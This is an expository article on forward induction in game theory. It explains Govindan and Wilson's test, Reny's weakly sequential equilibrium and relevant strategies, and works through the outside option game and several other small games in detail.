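# Forward induction and the Govindan–Wilson test: relevant strategies and the selection of equilibrium outcomes

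## Why an unexpected move can carry information

Forward induction is a principle in game theory, the mathematical study of situations in which each participant's result depends on what the others do. According to this principle, a player who sees an opponent make an unexpected move should look for an explanation that makes the move a sensible choice and, if there is one, use it to predict what the opponent will do next. Game theorists use the idea mainly to narrow down predictions. Many games have several equilibria, which are patterns of behavior that no single player has a reason to depart from, and some of these are equilibria only because the players would interpret an unexpected move in an odd way.

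The name "forward induction" dates from the 1980s. Govindan and Wilson's *On Forward Induction* (2009) gave a general definition for games whose players remember what they have seen and done. The definition starts from a predicted outcome and separates the strategies that could make sense for a player who expects that outcome from those that could not. It uses a few standard concepts, and one small game can introduce nearly all of them.

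### The outside option game

Priscilla Man (2009), in *Forward Induction Equilibrium*, uses the following form of the game. Player 1 chooses between Out and In. Out ends the game and gives each player 2. After In, the players move simultaneously: player 1 picks T or B, and player 2 picks L or R. The payoffs, with player 1's listed first, are (3,1) for T and L, (1,3) for B and R, and (0,0) for the two mismatches. The part after In is an old example known as the battle of the sexes, in which both players want to match but disagree about which match is better.

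Payoffs represent everything the players care about, and each player tries to maximize his or her own expected payoff. Player 1's sure payoff of 2 is less than the 3 she gets from her favorite match but more than the 1 she gets from player 2's favorite. This ordering matters much more than the exact numbers.

A game tree, or extensive form, shows who moves when and what each player knows when moving. In this game, player 1 first picks Out, which ends the game, or In. If she picks In, she then picks T or B, and player 2 picks L or R. Every path through the tree ends in a pair of payoffs. Player 2 does not know whether player 1 picked T or B, so the points after T and B form one information set, a group of decision points that the player moving there cannot tell apart. He does know that she picked In, because otherwise he would have no move. The dispute about forward induction is over what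 he should infer from that.

Some trees also contain random events, which theorists treat as moves by an extra player called Nature. Almost all of the theory assumes perfect recall, meaning that players never forget what they knew or which moves they made. Hillas and Kohlberg (1996), in *Foundations of Strategic Equilibrium*, express this as the condition that all paths in the tree to a player's information set must pass through the same earlier information sets of that player, with the same choices made there.

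A pure strategy is a complete plan, with one choice for each of the player's information sets. Player 1 therefore has four, each combining Out or In with the choice of T or B she would make after In. It looks strange to specify a choice after In when she plans to play Out. Man, following the economist Philip Reny, interprets a strategy as having two parts. One is the player's actual plan, which covers the points she can reach while following it. The other is the other players' prediction of what she would do if she departed from that plan. Forward induction restricts those predictions.

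A mixed strategy assigns probabilities to pure strategies. It can describe a player who actually randomizes or, as van Damme (2002) points out in *Strategic Equilibrium*, another player's uncertainty about what she will do. A behavioral strategy assigns separate probabilities to the moves at each information set. Under perfect recall, either description can be used, because Kuhn proved in 1953 that for every mixed strategy some behavioral strategy gives the same probabilities over the endpoints, whatever the other players do. The outcome is this probability distribution over endpoints. Different strategies can have the same outcome. For example, choosing Out leads to (2,2) for certain, whether the player planned to play T or B had she not chosen Out.

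The same game can be written as a table, called the normal form, in which each player picks a whole strategy in advance. The two Out strategies always give identical payoffs, so combining them into one row gives the reduced normal form. Here T and B mean In followed by T and In followed by B.

| Player 1's strategy | Player 2 picks L | Player 2 picks R |
|---|---|---|
| T | (3,1) | (0,0) |
| B | (0,0) | (1,3) |
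| Out | (2,2) | (2,2) |

The reduction removes exact duplicates and any other redundant pure strategy, meaning one whose payoffs to all players equal those of some mixture of the same player's other strategies. For example, we could add a fourth row that meant "toss a fair coin between Out and T", with payoffs (2.5, 1.5) against L and (1, 1) against R. Player 1 could already toss the coin herself, so the reduced normal form would leave this row out.

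### Equilibria and empty threats

A Nash equilibrium, which John Nash defined in 1950, is a combination of strategies, one per player, in which each strategy is a best reply to the others. Van Damme gives the classical reason for caring about it. A theory that recommends a strategy to every player is self-defeating if the players know the theory and one of them can gain by ignoring the recommendation.

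Played on its own, the battle of the sexes has three equilibria. Two are (T,L) and (B,R), where neither player gains by switching alone. In the third, player 1 picks T with probability 3/4 and player 2 picks L with probability 1/4. Player 1 then expects 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 from T and 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from B. Player 2 expects 1 × 3/4 = 3/4 from L and 3 × 1/4 = 3/4 from R. Each player is therefore indifferent between the two moves and has no reason to change the odds.

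Now suppose player 1 again has the outside option, which gives her 2. If player 2 would play L with probability q when he gets to move, T gives player 1 an expected payoff of 3q and B gives her 1 − q, which is at most 1. Out is therefore her best choice whenever q is at most 2/3. If she chooses Out, player 2 never moves, so any q is a best reply for him. Each q from 0 to 2/3 thus gives a Nash equilibrium with the outcome Out, and these equilibria differ only in what player 2 would do if he got to move.

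That kind of freedom worried Reinhard Selten in the 1960s, and Hillas and Kohlberg illustrate the problem with a two-move game. Player 1 can stop, which pays (2,5), or continue, in which case player 2 chooses between (4,1) and (0,0). In one Nash equilibrium, player 1 stops because she expects player 2 to pick (0,0). He loses nothing by planning this, because he never has to carry it out. But if she did continue, he would take 1 for himself rather than 0, so his threat is empty and she should continue.

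Selten's remedy was subgame perfection. A subgame is a part of the tree that begins at a single decision point and does not split any information set. An equilibrium is subgame-perfect if it induces an equilibrium in every subgame. The simplest form of backward induction finds these equilibria by working from the end of the tree to the beginning, replacing each subgame with the payoffs of one of its equilibria.

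In the outside option game, the part after In is a subgame with the three equilibria already listed. If player 1 expects (T,L) there, she goes in and gets 3. If she expects (B,R), going in would give her 1, and if she expects the randomized equilibrium, it would give her 3/4, so in both cases she chooses Out and gets 2. Out is therefore a subgame-perfect outcome, supported by two of the three equilibria of the subgame. Player 2's plan to play R is also credible, because R is his best reply if he thinks player 1 will play B.

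### Beliefs after a move that nobody expected

Subgame perfection can fail to rule out empty threats when a game tree contains hidden moves. Hillas and Kohlberg vary the stop-or-continue game by giving player 1 two ways to continue that player 2 cannot tell apart. Player 2 still does better with the friendly reply in either case. But no subgame starts at his move, because he could be at either of two points in the tree, so subgame perfection does not rule out his empty threat.

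David Kreps and Robert Wilson closed the gap in 1982 with sequential equilibrium, which adds beliefs to strategies. A belief assigns, at each information set, probabilities to the decision points in it. In a sequential equilibrium, every player acts optimally at every information set, reached or not, given the beliefs there and the others' strategies, and the beliefs must be consistent. Consistency needs its own definition because the ordinary rule for updating probabilities would require dividing by zero at an information set that has probability zero.

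Kreps and Wilson's solution was to imagine small mistakes, or trembles, so that every player chooses every available move with at least some tiny probability. The players then reach every information set with positive probability, and Bayes' rule gives a definite belief at each. Beliefs are consistent if they are the limit of the beliefs along some sequence of trembles that shrinks to zero.

In the outside option game, suppose player 1 plays Out but would play B after In, and player 2 plays R. Suppose also that each of player 1's two choices goes wrong independently with probability 1/100. She then reaches T, which takes two slips, with probability 1/10,000, and B, which takes one, with probability 99/10,000. Player 2, seeing In, is therefore 99 percent sure of B, and his belief approaches certainty as the slips become rarer. R is the best reply to B, B is the best reply to R, and player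 1 prefers the 2 she gets from Out to the 1 she would get from In. Out is therefore also a sequential equilibrium outcome.

Because the calculation assumes that slips are independent, a slip at the first choice gives player 2 no information about the second. In his MIT lecture notes *Equilibrium Refinements*, Wolitzky (2024) describes two features of the definition as restrictive, namely independence across players and information sets and the requirement that all players agree about how likely the various slips are. Hillas and Kohlberg also regard consistency as the less natural half of sequential equilibrium, although they cite later work that makes a better case for it.

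### The argument against staying out

Forward induction leads to a different belief. If player 2 expected Out but finds that he has a move to make, he can reason that player 1 gave up a sure payoff of 2. B would have given her at most 1, so unless she made a mistake, she intended T. Against T, L gives him 1 and R gives him 0, so he should play L. Player 1 can anticipate this reasoning, in which case she expects 3 from going in and prefers that to the 2 she gets from Out.

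Out is optimal for player 1 only if player 2 would play R at least a third of the time. If he puts probability p on B, L earns him 1 − p and R earns him 3p, so he is willing to play R only when p is at least 1/4. The outcome Out therefore requires him to believe, with probability at least 1/4, that a player who gave up 2 did so to play B, which earns her at most 1. Sequential equilibrium permits that belief, but forward induction excludes it.

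The order of moves after In does not matter. Hillas and Kohlberg use a near-identical game from Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens, in which the outside option gives (2,5) and the two matches give (4,1) and (1,4). They remark that if player 2 had to move before player 1's second choice, the argument would need only a change of tense, from what player 1 must have done to what she will do. The argument also works without a game tree. In the table, player 2's choice affects the payoffs only if player 1 has picked T or B, so he can ask before play begins which of the two she could have had a reason to pick, and he reaches the same answer.

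### A slip or a plan

Wolitzky distinguishes backward from forward induction by how players interpret a deviation, a move that the equilibrium did not predict. Backward induction fits the view that deviations are mistakes. If Player 1 meant to choose Out and slipped, the others have no reason to change what they expect her to do in that part of the game. Forward induction fits the view that deviations are deliberate attempts to influence what the others do. In van Damme's phrase, players should interpret past actions, whenever possible, as part of a "grand plan" that is optimal over the whole game.

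Under either reading, player 2 has to give up part of the original equilibrium when he sees In. If player 1 were rational and certain that he would answer with R, she would never go in, not even to play T, which would earn her 0. He can drop the assumption that she acted rationally, and then a slip is a natural explanation. Or he can drop the assumption that she was sure of his reply. T was a reasonable choice if she thought L had a probability of at least 2/3, but no belief about his reply makes B reasonable. Man describes forward induction as a commitment to the second option, in which the others believe, as long as they can, that the deviator maximizes her payoff and knows the equilibrium outcome, though perhaps not what would follow a departure from it.

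Whether a skeptic accepts this argument probably depends mainly on how much of the game the players' shared understanding is taken to cover. Someone who believes that player 1 and player 2 share an understanding of the whole game, including the parts nobody expects to reach, has good reason to treat an unexpected move as a slip. If the players are thought to share only an understanding of what will actually happen, there is good reason to look for a plan behind the move. The second view seems more natural when the players' agreement comes from experience, since experience teaches them little about the parts of a game that never occur.

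The qualification "whenever possible" matters. Hillas and Kohlberg discuss a game in which player 1 can take 3 at once and no later endpoint gives her more than 2. No plan could justify declining the 3, so if she does, player 2 can infer nothing about her intentions. He may even doubt that she will act rationally from then on. Some critics use this to object to backward induction, which assumes that players who have acted irrationally will act rationally later. Doubt about player 1's rationality has less force in the outside option game, where the unexpected move has a good explanation.

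An unexpected move may also mean that player 1's payoffs differ from the ones player 2 assumed. Perhaps player 1 is one of a few people who enjoy the (B,R) match more than an ordinary player does, and went in to get it. Drew Fudenberg, Kreps and David Levine studied this idea in 1988. According to Hillas and Kohlberg's summary of the result, if a deviation may show that the deviator's own payoffs differ from the stated ones, any equilibrium that remains optimal against some small random departures in the normal form is self-enforcing. Out supported by R meets that condition, so the forward induction argument no longer rules it out. The argument therefore requires player 2 to be more confident about player 1's payoffs than about player 1's expectations, which may be reasonable in a laboratory with posted payoffs but may well not be in a dispute between two firms.

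Man also concludes that analyzing the subgame as a separate game discards information. If the battle of the sexes is played on its own, there is no reason to reject (B,R), where each player strictly prefers not to deviate. In the larger game, (B,R) is no longer a sound prediction, because player 2 has learned something from the fact that the subgame was reached.

### A name without a general definition

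Kohlberg and Mertens used the term "forward induction" in 1986 for a property of what they called stable sets of equilibria. The idea was a little older. Man traces the earliest iterative method for finding reasonable beliefs in a game tree to David Pearce in 1984, and notes that similar assumptions appeared in bargaining theory in 1985. The 1986 paper named the idea and described it as a property of one particular solution, but did not provide a test that one could apply to any proposed outcome of any game.

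Dominance alone might provide such a test. A strategy is weakly dominated if another does at least as well against everything the opponents might do and strictly better against something; otherwise it is admissible. In the outside option game, Out gives player 1 a higher payoff than B against both L and R, so we can delete B. L then does at least as well as R for player 2 in both remaining rows and better in one, so we can delete R. T is now player 1's best row, so these two deletions reproduce the forward induction argument.

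The order of deletion can change the result. Hillas and Kohlberg give a game in which player 1 has one good strategy, which pays her 2 if player 2 goes left and 1 if he goes right, and two bad strategies, X and Y, which always pay her 0. Player 2 gets 1 if he plays left against X or right against Y, and 0 otherwise. If Y is deleted first, left weakly dominates right, and player 1 ends up with 2. If X is deleted first, right weakly dominates left, and she ends up with 1. Since X and Y are both bad strategies, and rationality gives player 2 no reason to think one less unlikely than the other, a rule that forces a choice between them cannot be the general principle.

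Progress came instead in special classes of games. In 1987 In-Koo Cho and Kreps, and separately Jeffrey Banks and Joel Sobel, worked out definitions for signaling games, where an informed player's move may reveal what she knows. Van Damme proposed a minimal requirement in 1989, and Nabil Al-Najjar built on it in 1995 for two-player games with several stages. In 1996 Kohlberg, who had helped to introduce the term, still wrote with Hillas that a formal definition had "proved a little elusive".

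Govindan and Wilson's definition of forward induction appeared 23 years after the term. It covers any number of players and does not depend on deleting strategies in some order. Their main theorem covers only two-player games with generic payoffs, meaning payoffs without special coincidences. For example, if the outside option gave player 1 a payoff of exactly 3, she would be indifferent between taking it and going in to play T against L, and each way of randomizing between the two would be an equilibrium with a different outcome. Man uses "generic" for trees that have only finitely many Nash equilibrium outcomes, which excludes that case. The example works the same way for any outside-option payoff strictly between 1 and 3.

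## Relevant strategies: what a player who knows the outcome might still do

A player who expects a certain outcome may still be unsure what would happen if she departed from it. To describe that uncertainty, Govindan and Wilson used a kind of equilibrium that Reny (1992) had proposed in *Backward Induction, Normal Form Perfection and Explicable Equilibria*. It requires less than sequential equilibrium, but only at information sets that a player's own choices prevent her from reaching.

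### Excluded information sets

A strategy excludes one of the player's own information sets if she cannot reach it while following that strategy, whatever the others do. In *A Characterization of Reny's Weakly Sequentially Rational Equilibrium*, Cao and Dang (2025) express this as a product of the probabilities that the strategy gives to her own earlier moves on the way to the information set. The strategy excludes the set if the product is zero. If she has no earlier moves, the product is 1, so no strategy of hers can exclude the set. Under perfect recall, every path into the information set contains the same moves of hers, so the product is the same for every path.

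In the outside option game, player 1 chooses between T and B after her own move In. If she plays Out for certain, the product is 0 and her strategy excludes that choice. If she plays In with probability 1/100, the product is 1/100 and her strategy does not exclude it. Player 2 has no earlier move, so his product is always 1.

An information set can therefore go unreached without being excluded in this sense. When player 1 stays out, play reaches neither her choice between T and B nor player 2's choice between L and R. She excluded her own choice by staying out, but player 2 did nothing to exclude his, and he would have to make it if she went in.

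### Weakly sequential equilibrium

Sequential equilibrium requires every player to act optimally at every information set. Reny objected that this requirement is hard to justify in parts of the game that players can reach only by violating it. As Cao and Dang summarize the argument, once a player has deviated, the others have no reason to believe that she will go on to act optimally against the original equilibrium strategies. Reny therefore dropped the requirement at information sets that a player's own strategy excludes and kept it elsewhere.

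The formal definition starts from an assessment, which is a pair (b, μ) of behavioral strategies b and beliefs μ. The assessment must be consistent, as sequential equilibrium also requires. It is a weakly sequential equilibrium if, for every player i and every information set h of player i that bᵢ does not exclude,

E(uᵢ | h; bᵢ, b₋ᵢ, μ) ≥ E(uᵢ | h; b′ᵢ, b₋ᵢ, μ) for every strategy b′ᵢ of player i.

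Here uᵢ is player i's payoff and b₋ᵢ is the other players' strategies. Each side is the payoff player i expects from h onward, given the beliefs at h. Cao and Dang use the same definition but call the concept "weakly sequentially rational equilibrium".

Nash equilibrium requires the same inequality, but only at information sets that all the players' strategies together reach with positive probability. Reny's concept also requires it at information sets that a player's own strategy allows but the others' strategies rule out. This removes the empty threat in the stop-or-continue game, where player 2 planned to choose (0,0) over (4,1) if player 1 continued. Player 2 has no earlier move, so his own strategy cannot exclude his information set, and he must choose a payoff of 1 over 0 there. Man notes that Reny's concept differs from sequential equilibrium only in games where some player moves more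 than once along a path. Cao and Dang prove that every finite game with perfect recall has a weakly sequential equilibrium.

A strategy's move at an information set that its own earlier moves rule out no longer has to be optimal. Reny reads a strategy as a plan plus a prediction, and on that reading the move is part of what the other players predict. Siniscalchi (2022), in *Structural Rationality in Dynamic Games*, likewise treats optimality at such an information set as a statement about the other players' beliefs rather than as part of the player's own decision.

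In the outside option game, suppose player 1 plays Out but would play T with probability t if she went in. Because she never goes in, t does not affect her payoff, but consistency requires player 2 to assign probability t to T if he sees In.

Now let t be 3/4 and let player 2 play L with probability 2/3. After In, player 1 would earn 3 × 2/3 = 2 from T and 1/3 from B, so she would never choose B if she were acting optimally. Yet player 2 expects B with probability 1/4. Sequential equilibrium rules this out, but weakly sequential equilibrium allows it because player 1 plans to stay out and so never reaches the choice between T and B.

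The inequality compares player 1's strategy with every alternative, including ones in which she does better by departing from what the others expect. Suppose player 2 played L with probability 0.8. Going in and then playing as predicted would earn player 1 3/4 × 2.4 + 1/4 × 0.2 = 1.85, which is less than 2. Going in to play T would earn her 2.4, so Out is not optimal and this is not an equilibrium. Cao and Dang use this distinction between a player's predicted play and her best play in their method for finding these equilibria. Alongside the equilibrium strategies, they keep an auxiliary set that specifies the best each player could do from each information set onward, and they use the auxiliary strategies for a player's later moves when they check her current one.

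### The definition of relevance

Govindan and Wilson call a pure strategy relevant for an outcome if it is optimal, in some weakly sequential equilibrium with that outcome, at every information set it does not rule out. Zheng (2017), in *Strong Forward Induction*, restates the definition and makes explicit that the player judges optimality using her beliefs in that same equilibrium.

A strategy can be relevant for one outcome and irrelevant for another. The outcome in which player 1 goes in and the players choose T and L, with payoffs (3,1), comes from only one equilibrium, in which player 1 is certain to play T and player 2 is certain to play L. Out would give player 1 a payoff of 2 instead of 3, so it is irrelevant for this outcome. R is also irrelevant, because it would give player 2 a payoff of 0 instead of 1. Both strategies are relevant when the predicted outcome is Out.

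A strategy is relevant if it is a best reply to the other players' behavior in at least one equilibrium with the predicted outcome. The player doesn't have to use the strategy in that equilibrium, but it must give her the same expected payoff there as the one she does use. Different strategies can be relevant because of different equilibria.

The optimality condition applies at every information set that the candidate strategy does not rule out, even if the equilibrium strategy rules it out. If player 1's equilibrium strategy is Out, the equilibrium conditions do not restrict her choice between T and B. But the strategy "go in and play T" reaches that choice, so it is relevant only if T is optimal there. "Out, and T if I were to go in" and "Out, and B if I were to go in" are either both relevant or both irrelevant, because they differ only at a choice that neither reaches.

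Man's motivation is that a player who follows her plan knows the outcome it produces, but may be wrong about what the others predict she would do after a deviation, and so about how they would respond. She may have in mind another equilibrium with the same path of play but different behavior off it. If she then deviates, the others can still regard her as a player who knows the outcome and maximizes her payoff, and such a player uses only relevant strategies.

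Players could quite plausibly know the outcome but not the rest of the equilibrium. Siniscalchi, using the same game and payoffs, considers an experimenter who wants to check that a player who stays out does so because she expects R. Offering her a bet on player 2's move gives her no incentive to answer truthfully, because player 2 never moves if she stays out and the bet can't be settled. A bet on T against B, offered to player 2 after In, fails because player 1 never goes in. In Siniscalchi's solution, players report complete strategies and the experimenter uses the reports to settle the bets, but this requires a stronger notion of rationality than Reny's.

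Man compares this approach with Andrew McLennan's "justifiable equilibrium" of 1985 and the "explicable equilibrium" in Reny's 1992 paper. Both earlier concepts suppose that a deviator knows that play follows some equilibrium but is unsure which, so she may not know the outcome either. Such a player could sensibly choose Out even when everyone else expects (3,1), because she might think they are playing the equilibrium in which player 2 answers with R. Govindan and Wilson's definition rules out that explanation, since a player who knows that the outcome is (3,1) knows that going in will earn her 3. Man describes knowledge of the outcome as the stronger assumption.

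### Which strategies are relevant for Out

To find the relevant strategies for Out, we need all the weakly sequential equilibria in which player 1 stays out. Let q again be the probability that player 2 plays L, and let t be the probability he assigns to her having chosen T. Player 1 stays out only if q is at most 2/3. Player 2 prefers R when t is below 3/4, prefers L when t is above 3/4, and is indifferent when t equals 3/4.

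Player 2 cannot strictly prefer L, because then q would be 1 and player 1 would go in. That leaves two families of equilibria. In the first, he plays R for certain and assigns T a probability of at most 3/4. In the second, he assigns T a probability of exactly 3/4, and q can be anything from 0 to 2/3. The table gives player 1's payoffs from her three strategies at four values of q, where T and B again mean going in and then making that choice.

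| Probability of L | Out | T | B | Player 2's belief in T | Sequential equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 | at most 3/4 | only if he is sure of B |
| 1/4 | 2 | 3/4 | 3/4 | 3/4 | yes |
| 1/2 | 2 | 3/2 | 1/2 | 3/4 | no |
| 2/3 | 2 | 2 | 1/3 | 3/4 | no |

Out is optimal in every row, so it is relevant. T earns exactly 2 in the last row and less in the others. In the last row, T is also better than B when player 1 chooses between them, so it satisfies the condition at both of player 1's information sets and is relevant. B never earns more than 1, so no equilibrium with this outcome makes it relevant. L and R are both relevant for player 2, because each is optimal when he assigns probability 3/4 to T.

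T is thus relevant because of one equilibrium, at the edge of the range, where q = 2/3 and player 1 gains nothing by going in. In the informal argument, she went in hoping for 3. But to expect more than 2 from T, she would have to think that L had a probability above 2/3, and then she would not be expecting the outcome Out. If she does expect Out, q = 2/3 is the most optimistic view she can hold, and even that view does not justify B.

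The edge case arises whenever the outside option gives player 1 a payoff v between 1 and 3. She stays out as long as 3q is at most v, so the equilibria with outcome Out run up to q = v/3, where T earns exactly v. B earns at most 1, which is less than v, so T is relevant and B is not.

The relevant strategies change when v is outside that range. If v is 4, neither T nor B can earn as much as Out, so no strategy of going in is relevant. If v is 0.9, player 1 stays out when q is between 0.1 and 0.3. T earns 0.9 at q = 0.3 and B earns 0.9 at q = 0.1, so both are relevant. This makes sense because a player who gives up only 0.9 might be hoping for either match, so going in reveals little about her intentions.

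The equilibrium with q = 2/3 makes T relevant, even though player 2 in that equilibrium thinks there is a one-in-four chance that player 1 chose B, an irrelevant strategy. The definition uses this equilibrium only to describe something player 1 might expect. Govindan and Wilson treat separately what player 2 may believe when he actually sees In, and they restrict that belief to relevant strategies.

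### Why one equilibrium is not enough

Man shows why a relevant strategy cannot be defined simply as one that is optimal in the particular equilibrium under examination. Take the equilibrium in which player 1 stays out and player 2 would play R for certain. Against R, player 1 earns 2 from Out, 0 from T and 1 from B, so only Out would be relevant. No relevant strategy would then reach player 2's information set, so a rule confining beliefs to relevant strategies would not restrict his beliefs there, and he could still believe that player 1 had chosen B.

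The same is true of every equilibrium in the range except the last one. At q = 1/2, for example, T earns 1.5 and going in is still a mistake. The simpler definition would rule out player 2's belief only at q = 2/3, and the outcome would survive even then, because all the other equilibria would still support it.

A player who is sure of every detail of the equilibrium has no reason to leave it, except perhaps where she is indifferent. To explain a deviation as a sensible choice, we have to assume that she expects something else. Letting her consider every equilibrium with the same outcome allows her other expectations while still limiting what she can believe. In the outside option game, she may expect player 2 to play L with any probability q up to 2/3, but not with certainty.

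### Why sequential equilibrium would hide the deviation

Govindan and Wilson could have kept sequential equilibrium and let the deviator be unsure which sequential equilibrium was being played. In the tree where player 1 first chooses In and then T or B, this would make T irrelevant.

A sequential equilibrium requires player 1's choice after In to be optimal even when she plans to stay out, so play after In must be one of the three equilibria of the battle of the sexes. If the players would match on T and L, she would go in, so only two sequential equilibria lead to Out, one with q = 0 and one with q = 1/4. Going in to play T earns her 0 in the first and 3/4 in the second, both well below the 2 she gets from Out.

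If the definition used sequential equilibrium, no strategy that goes in would be relevant, because going in is worse for player 1 than staying out in every sequential equilibrium with outcome Out. Sequential equilibrium requires the prediction about player 1 to match what she would actually do, which leaves her with too little uncertainty to make going in worthwhile. Player 2 would then have no reason to read In as a sign of T.

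The result would also depend on whether player 1 makes her choice in a single move, which should not matter. Suppose she chooses among Out, T and B in one move, and player 2 moves only after T or B, without knowing which. Because player 1 moves only once, sequential and weakly sequential equilibrium coincide. If she trembles toward T three times as often as toward B, player 2 believes in T with probability 3/4 and can play L with probability 2/3. T is then relevant under either concept. In the original tree, T is relevant only under weakly sequential equilibrium.

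A small game that Siniscalchi uses for another purpose shows that hidden moves are not essential. Player 1 can stop, which pays (2,1), or continue. Player 2 can then stop, which pays (1,4), or continue. If he continues, player 1 chooses between (4,3) and (3,6). By backward induction, player 1 would take (4,3) at the end, so player 2 would stop, and player 1 would stop at once. In the only sequential equilibrium, continuing would earn her 1.

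The weakly sequential equilibria also include ones in which player 2 is less sure what player 1 would do at her last choice. Her plan to stop excludes that choice, so player 2 may predict that she would take (3,6) with probability 1/3. Continuing then earns him 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4, the same as stopping, so he is willing to continue with probability 1/3. Against that mixture, continuing and then taking (4,3) earns player 1 an expected 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 4 = 2, the same as stopping, so that strategy is relevant. Continuing and then taking (3,6) is irrelevant, because it reaches the last choice and earns her 3 there when she could have 4. Player 1 has a sensible reason to continue because player 2 gives some weight to a mistake that no relevant strategy includes.

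Not everyone will find Reny's concept, weakly sequential equilibrium, attractive for its own sake. With it, an equilibrium analysis does not have to treat deviations as unrelated slips. Man calls the choice to use it "more practical than philosophical" and leaves open whether the concept has a sound philosophical basis.

Another defect of the weaker concept is that it can count weakly dominated strategies as relevant. Suppose the payoff when player 2 stops in Siniscalchi's game is (2,4) instead of (1,4). Stopping at once always gives player 1 a payoff of 2, while continuing with the plan to take (4,3) gives her 2 if player 2 stops and 4 if he continues. Stopping at once is therefore weakly dominated, but it is optimal if she is certain that player 2 will stop, so it is relevant for the outcome (2,1).

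This case depends on an exact tie between two payoffs. Man reports Reny's result that, for generic payoffs, weakly sequential equilibrium is equivalent to Selten's normal form perfect equilibrium, which excludes weakly dominated strategies. The normal-form definition of relevance excludes them in every game by requiring a relevant strategy to be a best reply also along a sequence of small trembles.

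## The test an outcome must pass

A player's strategy is relevant to an outcome if the player could sensibly use it while expecting that outcome. Govindan and Wilson's test restricts what the others may believe when that player surprises them. If relevant strategies could have led to that point, the others may believe only that the player is using a relevant strategy.

### Relevant information sets

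An information set is relevant for an outcome if some profile of relevant strategies, one for each player, reaches it. The strategies need not form an equilibrium, and each may be relevant because of a different equilibrium.

Zheng's restatement of the definition counts an information set as relevant only if every profile of relevant strategies reaches it, whereas Man and Dilmé (2025), in *Fully Self-Justifiable Outcomes*, require only that some profile does. Govindan and Wilson's own phrase is "reached by a profile of relevant strategies", and only the weaker requirement works. The strategies that produce the outcome are always relevant, and a profile made up of them never reaches an unexpected information set. If every profile had to reach an information set for it to be relevant, no unexpected information set would qualify, and the test would have no effect.

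### The procedure

For a proposed outcome, the test has five steps.

1. List the weakly sequential equilibria that produce the outcome.
2. Find each player's relevant strategies, meaning those that are optimal in at least one equilibrium on the list, at every information set they do not rule out.
3. Find the information sets that some profile of relevant strategies reaches.
4. At each of these, let the player who moves there give positive probability only to relevant strategies of the other players.
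5. Look for an equilibrium on the original list whose beliefs obey this limit. If there is one, the outcome satisfies forward induction. If there is none, the outcome fails.

Chance moves stay possible throughout, because Nature has no payoffs and so no reason to prefer one move to another.

Step 4 rests on Man's reading of relevance, in which the other players still assume that a deviator knows the outcome and maximizes her payoff. They cannot maintain this assumption at information sets that no relevant strategy reaches, so the limit on beliefs does not apply there. The limit also has little effect on a player who has deviated from his own strategy. He can still hold the required belief, but weakly sequential equilibrium does not require him to act on it.

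Step 4 has no effect at information sets that the outcome reaches. Bayes' rule determines the beliefs there, and those beliefs give weight only to strategies the players are using, all of which are relevant. An outcome can therefore fail the test only because of information sets that it does not reach but some relevant profile does.

### Out fails, and T with L passes

In the outside option game, the relevant strategies for Out are Out, T, L and R. B is irrelevant because it never earns player 1 more than 1. T reaches player 2's information set, so that set is relevant, and player 2 must be certain that player 1 chose T. But in every equilibrium with the outcome Out, he gives T a probability of at most 3/4. If he were certain of T, he would play L, which would pay him 1, while R would pay him 0. Player 1 would then get 3 from T and only 2 from Out, so she would go in. No equilibrium on the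 list passes step 4, so Out fails the test.

In the outcome where player 1 goes in and the players choose T and L, only T and L are relevant, and play reaches every information set. Player 2 is certain of T, as both Bayes' rule and step 4 require, so the outcome passes. The game has no other Nash equilibrium outcomes, so the test leaves this outcome as the only prediction.

### Beliefs about moves still to come

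An outcome can pass the test even when an unexpected move has a good explanation. In Siniscalchi's game, player 1 can stop for (2,1) or continue. Player 2 can then stop for (1,4) or continue, in which case player 1 chooses between (4,3) and (3,6). For the outcome (2,1), player 1's relevant strategies are to stop at once and to continue with the plan of taking (4,3).

Player 2's information set is therefore relevant, and he must believe that player 1 would take (4,3) at the end. He stops, because stopping earns him 4 and continuing would earn him 3. Player 1 would then get only 1 by continuing, so the outcome (2,1) passes the test. However, the test removes the equilibria with this outcome in which player 2 sometimes continues because he thinks player 1 might choose (3,6).

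In this game player 2 knows where he is in the tree, so the limit applies to his prediction of player 1's next move. The limit can apply there because, as Dilmé notes, Govindan and Wilson define beliefs over the other players' strategies. Man restates the limit in terms of decision points, and the two versions can give different answers. Suppose that after In player 2 picked L or R first, and player 1 then picked T or B without seeing player 2's choice. Player 2 could be at only one decision point, so a limit on beliefs about decision points would exclude nothing. He could still predict B and answer with R, and Out would pass. A limit on strategies excludes that prediction, because choosing In and then B is an irrelevant strategy, so Out fails as it does in the original tree.

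### How much the test leaves open

The test limits which strategies may receive positive probability, but not how much each relevant strategy receives. Suppose that staying out gives player 1 a payoff of only 0.9. T and B are then both relevant, and player 2 may divide his belief between them in any way. If he gives T probability 3/4, he is indifferent between L and R and can play L with probability 1/4. Going in then gives player 1 only 3/4 with either T or B, so she stays out and Out passes. The outcomes (3,1) and (1,3) also pass, since each gives player 1 more than 0.9 and play reaches every information set.

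The test treats all relevant strategies alike, even though many people would find T a likelier explanation than B here. T can bring player 1 a payoff of 3, while B can improve on the outside option by only 0.1. If player 2 gave T any probability above 3/4, he would answer with L, and player 1 would no longer stay out. A small change in the outside option can also change the result abruptly. All three outcomes pass when staying out pays 0.99, but only T with L passes when it pays 1.01, because B can then no longer earn as much as Out.

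The test adds no restriction at irrelevant information sets. If staying out gives player 1 a payoff of 4, no relevant strategy goes in, and player 2 may hold any belief about player 1 if player 1 does go in. Player 2 must still choose a best reply to that belief, because his own strategy does not exclude the information set where he moves.

This freedom causes no problem in a game where one player responds once to an unexpected move. As his belief shifts, his best replies shift without gaps, because he can mix whenever he is indifferent. If one belief kept player 1 from deviating and another made deviating profitable, some belief between them would have a best reply that left her indifferent. Deviating would then be optimal in an equilibrium with the same outcome, so his information set would be relevant.

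The argument can fail when several players respond to one another after the surprise, as a game that Dilmé constructs for a different purpose shows. Player 1 gets 4 if she stays out. If she goes in by either of two routes, three other players move in turn without seeing her choice or one another's. Depending on how they coordinate, going in gives her either 5 or at most 3.75. In the equilibria where she stays out, going in would give her at most 3.75, so neither route is relevant and the test doesn't restrict the last player's beliefs about which one she took. If he were certain that she had taken one particular route, going in would give her 5 and she would no longer stay out. But the outcome passes the test because he may instead believe that she took the other route, and that belief can support her staying out.

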